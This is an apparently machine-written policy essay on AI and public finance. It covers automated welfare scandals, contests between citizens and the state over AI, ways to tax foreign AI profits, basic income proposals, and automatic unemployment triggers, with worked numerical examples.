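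Automation also reduces the number of officials and soldiers who can refuse an unlawful order. This matters even when the software does the job no better than a clerk, because a clerk can delay a letter or talk to a journalist.

### Two automated welfare scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal show how much harm automated welfare decisions can do. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax authority combined harsh rules with a statistical model much simpler than today's AI models.

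From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit claims with their annual income from tax records. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would assume they had earned that much in every fortnight on benefits and demand repayment of money they were entitled to. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year, but at its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week. People had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old.

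A modern chatbot could have spotted the false averaging and drafted an appeal in minutes, but good appeals alone did not stop the scheme. From 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt, and the government kept collecting from everyone else. The government gave way in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. A royal commission later condemned the scheme. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) puts the sum involved at $2.4 billion.

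In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Officials often demanded a whole year's childcare benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid fee. A model chose which applications they should check and counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The officials did not know why it had picked a particular family, so having a human make the final decision gave parents little protection. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

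### When both sides use AI

The state would still have more power than citizens if both had the same AI model. It could run many more copies and combine the results with tax, bank and border records that citizens can't see. It can also stop a family's payments during a dispute, and a family with no savings may then have to settle even if its AI has written the better argument.

A surge in appeals can also harm people with strong cases. Suppose an agency can read 1,000 appeals a week and receives 1,000, of which 300 are justified. AI then raises the weekly number to 5,000, of which 600 are justified. If the agency still reads only 1,000, chosen at random, it will reach about 120 of the justified ones, so fewer than half as many people with good cases will win each week, even though twice as many have appealed.

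The agency could use AI to judge all 5,000 appeals. If the AI were right about 90% of the justified appeals and 90% of the unjustified ones, it would accept 540 justified appeals and refuse 60. It would also accept 440 unjustified ones, which would give the agency a reason to make the system stricter. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* describes a similar fear in American health care, that insurers will answer AI-written appeals with more AI of their own.

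Governments have so far responded cautiously. In the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments introduced AI tools in 21 and made applying harder in 14. Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* predicts that the volume of submissions will overwhelm the bureaucracy, whereas Schmitz and colleagues find only moderate strain to date. They warn that fees and compulsory appointments, the quickest remedies, deter poorer and more vulnerable people most.

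Governments may also cut benefits if more people claim them. Suppose a million people are entitled to £100 a month and 70% claim it, which costs £70 million a month. If AI helped everyone to claim, the cost would rise to £100 million. A government that refused to spend more could cut the benefit to £70. The people who had missed out would gain, but at the expense of those who were already claiming.

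In *The end to governing in prose*, Loosemore (2026) suggests that the state should work out what people are owed and make them an offer, instead of waiting for a claim. This would help people who never apply, but the state would need to know much more about their lives, and the rules would have to be simple enough for a machine to apply. A basic income avoids most of this trade-off because officials need to know only who someone is and whether they live in the country. It also leaves much less for citizens and the state to dispute using AI.

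### Would spreading AI protect citizens?

Drago and Laine think widely available AI would give citizens more power over the state if governments and companies combine it with two other measures. They call their programme "avert, diffuse, democratize". Diffusion means giving people open models, local computing power and tools that make their work more valuable, so that the state and employers have a reason to keep investing in people. It should also leave more people owning part of the AI economy when human work becomes less important. Averting means developing defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered pandemics, because a catastrophe would give governments a reason to tightly restrict the technology. To strengthen democracy, they propose faster courts, stricter anti-corruption laws and better ways for politicians to learn what voters want. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*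 proposes adding citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people debate policy.

Public AI, in which a public body develops or runs a model as a service for everyone, is another way to spread access. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. If a government published a model's weights and later shut down its own chatbot, people who had downloaded the weights could still run the model, but those who relied on the state to run it would lose access.

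These measures would make citizens better informed and less dependent on a few companies, but would not necessarily give them anything the state needs. In the earlier bargaining example, a more eloquent demand would not have changed the government's calculation, and neither would a better-organised strike if machines kept working. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) similarly argues that modern democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last.

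Drago and Laine accept that making people more productive won't keep them economically necessary forever. They argue for doing it anyway because it gives people time to acquire assets and strengthen institutions while they are still needed. This is a good argument for starting early, but it is weaker as a plan for full automation, when owning assets would matter far more than having access to AI. Someone with free use of an excellent model but no land, shares or machines would still need another source of income.

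### The votes on data centres

In November 2026, American voters showed that they could obstruct the AI industry without special access to its technology. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten states, most of which would restrict data center construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

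The voters had power because AI companies need land, electricity and water, and local law gave residents a say over how these are used. This kind of power does not depend on people having jobs. A town that can refuse a data centre can also demand a share of its income in return for approval, and that money could pay for a local dividend.

However, these votes took place where opponents had already organised, so they don't show how the whole country would vote. Companies can build in another town, and a state or national government may be able to overrule local restrictions. Blocking construction could also make computing power scarcer and AI more expensive, which would make it harder to spread access.

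### When citizens gain and when the state does

Citizens gain most from AI when they can see the evidence against them and when winning one case changes how the agency treats everyone else. *Beyond Explanation* lists challenges to automated benefit systems in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan in which people obtained full access to the evidence and got results. These may have been unusually strong cases, but an AI can't find the flaw in a calculation that an agency keeps secret. Citizens also need a choice of models, including some that neither the government nor a single company can withdraw, and enough money to live on during a dispute. Requiring agencies to continue payments until an independent tribunal decides the case would protect citizens more than a better chatbot would.

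The state gains most from AI when it can change the rules faster than citizens can challenge them, or combine people's records without a court's permission. The danger is greatest if the state has also automated its administration, police and army. Citizens who won a ruling could then have no one to enforce it, even if their AI were as good as the government's.

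## What can countries do if AI profits are earned abroad?

A country that buys its AI from abroad can tax its own companies and customers, but it has little power to tax the foreign supplier's profits. The taxes it can collect would not make up for those that displaced workers used to pay. They would help least in countries such as the Philippines, where many people work for customers overseas.

### A firm replaces 1,000 workers

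Suppose a firm has sales of $50 million a year before value added tax (VAT) and pays 1,000 local workers $40,000 each. It replaces them all with AI services bought from a foreign company for $25 million a year, and its sales stay the same. The state taxes wages and profits at 25% and adds 20% VAT to whatever people buy. It pays each displaced worker $12,000 a year. The workers spend everything they receive.

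| $ million a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 40 | 0 |
| Payments to the foreign AI company | 0 | 25 |
| Local firm's profit before tax | 10 | 25 |
| Income tax | 10 | 0 |
| Tax on the local firm's profit | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| VAT on the workers' spending | 5 | 2 |
| Support for the workers | 0 | 12 |
| State's balance | +17.5 | −3.75 |

The state is $21.25 million a year worse off. If the AI costs $5 million to provide, the foreign company makes $20 million in profit. A local supplier would have paid $5 million in tax on that profit, and its owners would have paid VAT on what they spent at home.

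The state keeps the VAT on the firm's own sales. If its customers are local consumers, this is $10 million both before and after, because VAT applies to the whole price, including the part that pays for imported AI. The firm can deduct any VAT it pays on the AI, so the import adds no VAT revenue.

The tax the state can collect from the local firm depends on the price of the AI. A supplier with no serious rival could charge almost the $40 million that the workers cost. The local firm's profit would then fall back to about $10 million, and the tax on it to $2.5 million.

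### A model of an economy that imports AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models the same problem across a whole economy. The model has 2,000 households, a business sector, a government and the rest of the world, and every payment by one of them is income for another. Robots gradually take over routine work and AI takes over office work. Robot owners earn only a normal return, because anyone can build more robots. The owner of the AI charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value that office work adds, or about 13% of national output. Local businesses pay this markup as a licence fee, which they deduct from their taxable profits.

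One parameter sets the share of the AI that foreigners own. If residents own the AI, as Wossnig assumes for the United States, the fee stays in the country. This makes wealth there more unequal, but a wealth tax can collect from the owners. A domestic wealth tax can't collect from foreign owners, as in Wossnig's British case. The table shows the British case in the long run.

| Policy | Revenue from taxes on capital and AI, share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital |
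|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company tax only | 0% | 69% |
| 15% robot tax | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy, with data centres at home | 5.2% | 48% |

Even the last package would not pay for the $12,000 basic income in the earlier examples, which takes 24% of income.

The model's ranking of the taxes is more reliable than its amounts. The ranking holds whether the markup is 10% or 40%, but the markup is an assumption, and Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money. In the model, company tax raises nothing because competition eventually removes local firms' profits, whereas the firm in the example above still pays $6.25 million. The model also leaves out VAT, the tax that an importing country can keep most easily.

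The figures for foreign ownership also depend on the assumption that the AI owner spends its fees on local shares. If it took all its fees home as goods instead, it would end up owning none of the country's capital. Output would still be 25% to 30% lower, because less money would go into local investment.

Moving data centres abroad does not reduce what the AI levy raises, since the levy depends on where the customers are. But the AI company can book its fees in a low-tax country. When Wossnig assumes this is easier to do, revenue under the full set of taxes falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%. The company might also offer less AI in a country that taxes it, which cuts output by about a fifth in one version of the model.

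Competition from open models, which Wossnig also considers, would shrink the foreign owner's fee without a tax. Wossnig argues that it would leave the state nothing to collect, but the example suggests that the state would collect more profit tax, at least at first. If an open model cut the firm's AI bill from $25 million to $8 million, profit tax would rise by $4.25 million, more than the $2.5 million that a 10% levy on the original bill would raise. That gain would shrink once rival firms had made the same saving, because customers would then get most of the saving through lower prices.

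### An earlier simulation of the whole world

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 world regions where businesses choose between older production methods and new ones that need more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, the decline in the American labour share speeds up tenfold, and capital's share of income rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060.

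By 2050 this makes US output more than 70% higher than it would otherwise be, but it barely changes world output. American companies adopt the new methods at once because US labour is expensive and capital is cheap. Their demand for investment raises interest rates everywhere, and countries that keep the older methods grow more slowly because investors take their money elsewhere. China does not adopt the newest methods until 2046.

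Benzell and Ye then add a basic income of $5,000 a year in the United States, on top of existing benefits. Funding it through a progressive income tax, VAT or the current mix of personal taxes benefits the lowest-earning 76% of Americans, makes higher earners worse off and lowers output by 2% to 3% by 2050. Funding it through company tax makes every group worse off if the United States acts alone, because businesses move their capital abroad. They also test a form of basic capital that gives people an incentive to save rather than a gift of shares. Each young adult outside the top 4% of earners builds up about $50,000 in extra savings. Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain, but the taxes involved leave output 5% lower by 2100.

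Both simulations therefore suggest that ordinary company tax is a poor way for one country to fund a basic income, because the capital leaves (Benzell and Ye) or the profit was never in the country (Wossnig).

Benzell and Ye's assumption that low wages delay automation is less convincing for AI that companies rent online. A firm in Nairobi can use it without financing a data centre, so local interest rates matter less. And if a call centre in Manila serves an American bank, the bank decides whether to automate the work.

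### Countries that sell office work

*Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) lists Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines as countries with large workforces in outsourced services, customer support and data work. Industry associations counted about 5.8 million technology and outsourcing workers in India in the year to March 2025, and about 1.8 million in the Philippines in 2024. These are only about 1% of workers in India and under 4% in the Philippines, but the Philippine industry earned about $38 billion, or about 8% of the country's output. Kenya's industry is much smaller.

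These countries are exceptions among poorer ones. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated in 2025 that generative AI could affect 34% of jobs in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, where more people farm or trade in markets. Evidence of actual job losses is weaker. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest outsourcing company, said in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff, but its chief executive blamed mismatched skills rather than AI.

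If an American bank uses AI to replace 1,000 call-centre workers in Manila who earn $6,000 each, the Philippines loses $6 million in wages and the tax on them. The bank's savings and the AI company's fee both go to the United States. Because the customer and the supplier are both there, a Philippine tax on AI sales would raise nothing from this change. Taxing AI in the customer's country helps countries that import AI, but not those that lose export work to it.

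Few displaced workers in such countries could fall back on benefits. According to the ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26*, 32.4% of people in lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India and Kenya, have at least one social protection benefit, compared with 85.9% in high-income countries. Governments also have less to spend, since taxes come to less than 20% of output in India, Kenya and the Philippines, compared with about 34% in the average OECD country. Paying every Kenyan adult $22.50 a month, as GiveDirectly's trial does, would cost about $8 billion a year, more than a third of Kenya's tax revenue.

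### Who would have to agree

| Remedy | Who has to agree | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Higher VAT | The home parliament | Local customers pay most of it |
| Digital services tax | The home parliament, or every member state for an EU-wide tax | American tariffs |
| Tax on licence fees leaving the country | The home parliament, and the other country if a treaty limits the rate | The other country may refuse |
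| Global rules that give customers' countries a share of profits | The governments that ratify them, in practice including the United States | The United States would lose revenue |
| National fund that buys foreign AI shares | The home government | The upfront cost |
| International basic income | The countries that would pay, above all those with large AI companies | Their own voters |

### Digital services taxes

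A digital services tax applies to a company's revenue from local users, because revenue is harder to move abroad than profit. Britain has charged 2% since 2020. António Costa, the president of the European Council, has proposed that the EU charge 3% on revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and user data, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026). The draft does not list AI services. Even if the EU added them, the AI company in the example would owe only $750,000 on its $25 million of sales. An American group that opposes the levy estimates that it would raise about €35 billion over seven years, or about €11 a year for each EU resident.

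Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, sees "broad support" for the tax (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026). But all member states must agree to it, and Sweden, Malta, the Netherlands and Ireland are reluctant, according to Kitson (*White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*, 2026). Ireland's EU affairs minister, Thomas Byrne, warned that the tax could become "self-defeating" by making businesses less competitive (Euronews, *EU budget talks*, 2 December 2026). Ireland also benefits from the present arrangement, since some European customers of American AI companies, including OpenAI, sign their contracts with an Irish subsidiary.

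The larger obstacle is the United States, where President Trump has threatened an immediate 100% tariff on countries that levy digital services taxes (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*, 2026). The tariff would cost most countries far more than the tax brings in. Britain's tax raises roughly £800 million a year, while British companies sell around £60 billion of goods to Americans. In August 2026 the British government signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Canada and India had already dropped theirs. A bloc as large as the EU could retaliate with tariffs of its own, so it has a better chance of keeping such a tax than a country acting alone.

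### International tax talks in 2026

In January 2026, 147 countries and territories agreed on how the 15% global minimum tax would operate alongside American rules (OECD, *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*, 2026). The deal exempts multinational groups with American parent companies from the tax's main cross-border rules. A country can still top up the tax on profits that a company books there, but this doesn't help if an AI company has customers in the country and books no profit there.

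An earlier OECD plan would have given the countries where customers are located a share of the largest companies' profits, but it could not take effect without the United States. EY (2026) reports that governments want to return to the subject. According to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026), the G7 finance ministers have set the modest goal of reaching a "shared understanding" of the challenges by the end of the year.

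Developing countries have more influence at the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework with two protocols, one of them on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. Some governments also want to require countries to renegotiate existing tax treaties to fit the convention (Law360, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). Renegotiation matters because many treaties cap the tax on licence fees well below the 30% in Wossnig's model. However, the convention would bind only the countries that ratify it, and the United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Kenya could renegotiate a treaty with another country that ratified the convention, but it could not force the United States to accept a new tax on American companies.

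### Buying a share of foreign AI

A government can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does in listed companies around the world. This needs no tax treaty, and the shares may gain value at the same time as local workers lose their jobs. They would be useful insurance for the Philippines, whose outsourcing income could fall for the same reason that AI profits rise.

A fund that owns foreign shares would be expensive. To pay about 115 million Filipinos $100 a year each from a 5% return, it would need $230 billion, nearly half of the country's annual output. Norway could buy its shares with oil money, but the Philippines would have to raise taxes, borrow or spend less on schools and hospitals. Share prices already reflect the profits that investors expect, so the fund would make unusual gains only if AI companies did better than that. A foreign government can also freeze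 the assets, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. A small, broad fund is a sensible hedge for a country that can afford one, but it could not replace lost wages within a few years.

### A basic income across borders

In *Transformative AI*, a 2026 lecture at the Bank of England, Anton Korinek says he thinks AI's challenge to income distribution is most severe at the global level. An internationally funded basic income would address this directly, since it could pay people in countries that have neither AI companies nor many AI customers.

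Even a large fund could give each person very little if it paid everyone in the world. The Sanders bill's fund might receive $84 billion a year in dividends, or about $10 a year for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. Paying $270 a year, the amount in the Kenyan trial, to a billion of the world's poorest adults would cost $270 billion a year, more than the roughly $210 billion in total aid that the main donor countries gave in 2024.

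The United States and China would probably have to agree to give up revenue that their own citizens also want. Kenyans have even less bargaining power with the US Congress than unemployed Americans would, because they can't vote in American elections. Companies could commit to sharing their profits without waiting for governments. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI companies promise to give away part of their profits if these reached a set share of world output. Such a promise costs little while profits on that scale seem unlikely, but shareholders would have a strong reason to fight it once companies earned them.

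## How can a government prepare without knowing how many jobs will go?

A government can build a payment system and improve its labour data now, at modest cost, and pass laws that start larger support automatically if jobs disappear. However, most plans would tie the start of that support to the unemployment rate, which could stay low while AI pushed wages down.

### Acting too early or too late

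Suppose a country has 10 million workers and is considering a payment of $1,000 a month. If it waits until job losses are obvious, it will then need 18 months to pass a law, raise the money and build a payment system. The table compares starting the payment now with waiting, over those 18 months.

| Job losses | Start now: money that goes to people still in work | Wait: people without work who receive nothing |
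|---|---|---|
| Mild (2% of workers) | $176 billion | 200,000 |
| Severe (15%) | $153 billion | 1.5 million |
| Near-total (80%) | $36 billion | 8 million |

A government could tax back much of the basic income it pays to people in work, but it would then be raising taxes to prepare for job losses that might never happen.

A government could also build the payment system now, for perhaps $500 million, and hold back the payments. Suppose this cuts the delay before payments start from 18 months to three. In the severe case, 1.5 million people would receive an extra $22.5 billion in total. If a dollar does 20 cents more good for someone without a job than for the taxpayer who provides it, the net benefit is $4.5 billion. The system is then worth building if the chance of severe job losses is above about 11%. For near-total losses, a chance of about 2% is enough. The government therefore only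 has to judge whether the risk is above the relevant threshold, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

Planning with scenarios still takes judgement. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner thought it too difficult to attach probabilities to their scenarios for the United States. Anthropic has published three scenarios for 2030, but Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model behind them leaves out whether anyone can afford to buy what AI helps to produce. A government that relied on that model could underestimate how far mass layoffs would reduce consumer spending and tax revenue.

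Waiting lets a government aim its help at the harm that appears, but economic data arrive slowly and politicians take time to agree. Competition from Chinese imports cost the United States 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, and Dynan and colleagues note that much of the policy debate came after the damage had become entrenched. If AI makes a small group much richer, that group may be powerful enough to block new taxes by the time the problem is obvious.

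### Plans that grow with the damage

Anthropic (2026) ties its *Economic Policy Framework* to the American unemployment rate, which was 4.3% when the framework came out in June, according to Fortune.

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that move staff into new roles |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, monthly payments for people who exhaust it or can't find a first job, rules that slow layoffs |
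| Above past peaks | Longer and broader income support, new taxes, and possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or larger investment accounts |

The investment accounts come first because they need time to grow. At a 5% return, $5,000 becomes about $6,400 after five years and $21,600 after thirty. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not help people who lose their jobs soon.

The monthly payments would reach young people who have never qualified for unemployment insurance, but only once unemployment approached 10%. Unemployment is at 4%, and young Americans already seem to be finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. The plan also leaves a wide gap before its last stage. American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933, and it isn't clear what Anthropic would do at 15%.

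If high unemployment lasted for years, Anthropic's proposal would gradually replace benefits based on past wages with the same amount for all recipients. An analyst receiving $2,500 a month and a cashier receiving $1,200 might both move to $1,500, because it becomes harder to justify paying one of them more for a job that no longer exists. This offers a practical route from social insurance to a basic income. Anthropic also expects that governments would withdraw some of the early measures it proposes if demand for labour fell permanently, since those measures would keep tying people's income to employment.

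Anthropic has a financial interest in these policies. It sells AI that can replace workers, and it was moving towards a public share offering when it published the framework. Putting AI companies' shares into citizens' accounts would give millions of voters a reason to want those companies to prosper. Taxes on AI use appear only in the framework's last stage, so the company might pay little extra until unemployment had passed every previous peak. But rules that slowed layoffs could reduce its sales. Anthropic has also offered to help fund the measures and committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme.

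*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* rejects such plans from AI companies, arguing that people usually win a social contract by demanding it and that nobody yet knows what kind of economy advanced AI will create. The uncertainty is a weak objection to this framework, because it is a good reason to plan in stages. The first argument is stronger, because a company can withdraw an offer that nobody forced it to make.

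*A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) arranges its policies by how far automation has advanced. The plan starts with wage insurance, retraining and better benefit systems. In the medium term, it would reform taxes by raising them on consumption, large companies' profits or tokens. Public ownership of AI shares and universal services are mostly left for the long term. The stages can overlap, since translators may need long-term support while electricians are still in demand.

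Cheng and Schaal's timing for taxes seems safer than Anthropic's. A new tax can take years to design and introduce, but job losses could arrive within months. Cheng and Schaal cite research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. A country could therefore move from Anthropic's first stage to the second before its legislature finished debating how to pay for it.

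### Choosing a policy for several futures

In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind economists Jacobs and Imas evaluate eleven policies against four criteria: whether a policy strengthens people's agency and democracy, protects their welfare, holds up across different scenarios and is feasible for a government to implement.

These criteria can favour different policies. For example, extending unemployment insurance is relatively easy to put into practice, whereas a basic income would hold up better if most jobs disappeared.

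The DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, describes its pieces as conversation starters rather than Google's official view. Google has much the same financial interest as Anthropic.

A separate DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy, one that should not turn out much worse than the best choice in hindsight. The strategy consists mainly of a negative income tax, supported by targeted industrial policy. An automated multi-agent method produced the assessments, so the recommendation depends on that method's assumptions and is weaker evidence than experience with real programmes.

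There is still a good argument for the recommendation, because a negative income tax automatically pays people more when their earnings fall. The formula used earlier pays $12,000 minus 30% of earnings, so a translator who earns $30,000 receives $3,000. If AI reduces those earnings to $12,000, the payment rises to $8,400, even if the translator never becomes unemployed. The scheme costs little unless wages fall, and nobody has to decide when the crisis has begun. But it works only if officials find out quickly when earnings fall.

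### Would growth pay for the response?

Faster growth would ease pressure on the American budget, but not by enough to pay for a large basic income. Dynan and colleagues start from an official projection in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. They then add four possible effects of AI, assuming that policy does not change.

| Effect of AI over 30 years | Extra output by 2056 | Fall in number of workers | Federal debt in 2056, share of GDP |
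|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's income rises in proportion | 16% | None | 136% |
| The richest fifth receive all the gains | 16% | None | 126% |
| The same, but many people lose their jobs | 16% | 2% | 126% |
| Faster growth, with all gains going to the richest fifth's capital | 35% | 6% | 126% |

Debt is higher than today in every row. In the last row, output grows about twice as much as in the others, yet debt is no lower than in the two rows above. This is because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15% on the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% on all of the richest fifth's income. If that group received the gains partly as wages, debt would fall to 81% of GDP.

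Much of the improvement may also never happen. In the first case, debt is 39 percentage points lower than projected, and 30 of those points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. Retired people's pensions, for example, rise with prices, so they would fall further behind wages. But Congress has usually kept much of its other spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, and if it did so again, a large part of the saving would disappear.

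A basic income of $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Dynan and colleagues list it as an option only if all the gains go to capital. Even in that case, about 10 million workers lose their jobs, far fewer than under full automation, so the paper is a better guide to a severe shock than to an economy that hardly needs labour.

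One proposal is for the government to start now with a small, modernised version of the old trade adjustment programme and modest purchases of shares through a sovereign wealth fund. It could expand both if conditions worsened. Help with changing jobs would be useful even if AI had little effect, because trade and other technologies will continue to displace people.

The share purchases are riskier. If the government borrowed $100 billion at 4% and the shares returned 7%, it would gain $3 billion a year. If the shares fell by 30%, it would lose $30 billion and still owe the interest. Dynan and colleagues think the cost of acting early might not be large, but they do not estimate it.

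### How an automatic trigger works

A trigger is a rule that starts or stops support without a new vote. The law has to specify an indicator, a threshold, how long the indicator must stay beyond it, and when support ends. For example, Dynan and colleagues suggest that a government could start buying shares once capital's share of income rises above a set level.

Suppose a law pays unemployed people an extra $1,000 a month once the three-month average of the unemployment rate reaches 6%. The payments stop when the average falls below 5%.

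| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.8% | – |
| February | 5.4% | – |
| March | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| April | 6.8% | 6.1% |

The monthly rate passes 6% in March, but the average doesn't pass it until April. If the statistics agency publishes April's figure in early May, the first payments might arrive in June. Using the average delays payments but prevents false alarms. If a hurricane raised the rate from 4.8% to 6.5% for one month, the average would reach only 5.4%. A lower threshold for ending support keeps payments from switching on and off when unemployment hovers around 6%.

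The United States has had a trigger of this kind since 1970. Its Extended Benefits programme lengthens unemployment insurance in states with high unemployment. Anthropic wants to reform the programme because it can respond late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions.

Its rule for ending support is also badly suited to permanent job losses. Under one version, extra benefits continue only if a state's three-month average unemployment rate is at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. If unemployment jumped from 4% to 9% and stayed there, the benefits would end after about two years because 9% would no longer be an increase. A rule with only a fixed threshold would continue the benefits for as long as unemployment stayed above it.

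### What unemployment leaves out

An unemployment trigger can fail even when AI removes many jobs. Suppose a workforce of 1,000 people has 950 with jobs and 50 looking for work. AI then eliminates 60 jobs, and the new situation lasts for at least three months.

| What the 60 people do | People with jobs | People looking for work | Unemployment rate | Does support start at 6%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
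| Keep looking for work | 890 | 110 | 11% | Yes |
| Stop looking | 890 | 50 | 5.3% | No |
| Take other jobs at half the pay | 950 | 50 | 5% | No |

When mechanical switches replaced American telephone operators, the operators experienced both outcomes that the trigger misses. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, whose research Dynan and colleagues cite, found that a decade later the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working altogether.

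AI could also affect pay before it affects employment. Imas gives this as one of the two main conclusions of *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026), an essay written with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg. Anthropic recommends watching wages, underemployment, workforce participation and labour's share of income, but its framework sets levels only for unemployment. The measure in the Casar bill does not capture lower pay either.

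Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index that includes wages:

index = (100 − *E*) + *P* + 2 × (inflation − wage growth) × *E* ÷ 100.

Here *E* is the percentage of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs. *P* measures underemployment, mostly people who work part-time but want full-time work. Mills puts a healthy level of the index at 22. If the index stayed above 37 for six months, companies would pay a quarterly tax of a small percentage of their shares, or the equivalent in cash, to fund support. The tax would end when the index fell below a lower threshold, such as 33.

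The threshold is very high. Mills estimates that the index peaked at 35 after the 2008 financial crisis. If employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell from 80% to 74%, underemployment rose from 3% to 5%, and wages grew three percentage points more slowly than prices, the index would reach 26 + 5 + 4.4, or 35.4, and nobody would receive help. The high threshold protects companies from a new tax in an ordinary recession, but people who had lost their work would have to wait until conditions were even worse.

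The first payments would also be small. At an index of 37, the tax would take 0.15% of company shares each quarter. Mills projects that American companies will be worth $96 trillion in 2032, so the tax would raise about $580 billion a year. Adults would receive 60% of that, or roughly $1,300 each per year, unless the government limited payments to those in need.

The index also counts a lasting fall in wages only in the year it happens. Suppose wages fall 10% behind prices in one year and then keep pace with them, while employment stays at 80% and underemployment at 3%. The index rises to 39 in the first year, which starts the tax. It drops to 23 in the next, which ends the tax even though wages still buy 10% less than before.

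A government could set a rule that starts support automatically if pay after inflation fell 5% below its level in a fixed year, such as 2026, if employment among people aged 25 to 54 fell by three percentage points, or if unemployment averaged 6%. Using several indicators would cause more false alarms, so the first payments should be modest and grow if the problem persisted. A legislature could still repeal the rule, but it would have to vote openly to withhold support that people were expecting.

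### Lessons from pandemic payments

To send people money when a trigger is met, a government needs a register that confirms who each person is, whether they are alive and live in the country, and how to pay them. According to Cheng and Schaal, a lack of good labour data, benefit systems and payment infrastructure hampered pandemic relief around the world.

The United States could pay many people quickly because its tax authority already had their bank details. President Trump signed the law for the first round of universal-style payments on 27 March 2020, and money began to reach accounts about two weeks later. People whose details the tax authority lacked often waited weeks longer for a cheque, and many who were too poor to file a tax return had to register first. The experience helped the government pay faster in the third round, when the first payments arrived within about a week of the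 law in March 2021.

The Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, found that nearly 1.1 million of the first payments, worth about $1.4 billion, had mistakenly gone to people who had died. That was less than 1% of the roughly 160 million payments. Better links to death records could have prevented many of these errors.

Unemployment insurance had much bigger problems. Many states ran it on old computer systems that had trouble handling the number of claims and took months to add emergency benefits, as Anthropic notes. The watchdog later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic, was lost to fraud, partly because the temporary programme for self-employed people at first relied on applicants' own statements about their work and earnings.

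Old systems in many states also could not quickly calculate a higher percentage of each worker's lost wages, so Congress added a flat $600 a week. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than their previous pay.

Simple payments to nearly everyone were therefore faster and less vulnerable to fraud than payments that depended on a person's work history. This is good evidence for a basic income as an emergency payment. But much of the money went to people who had lost no income, and a single cheque is easier to administer than monthly payments, which the government has to update or stop when people move, emigrate or die.

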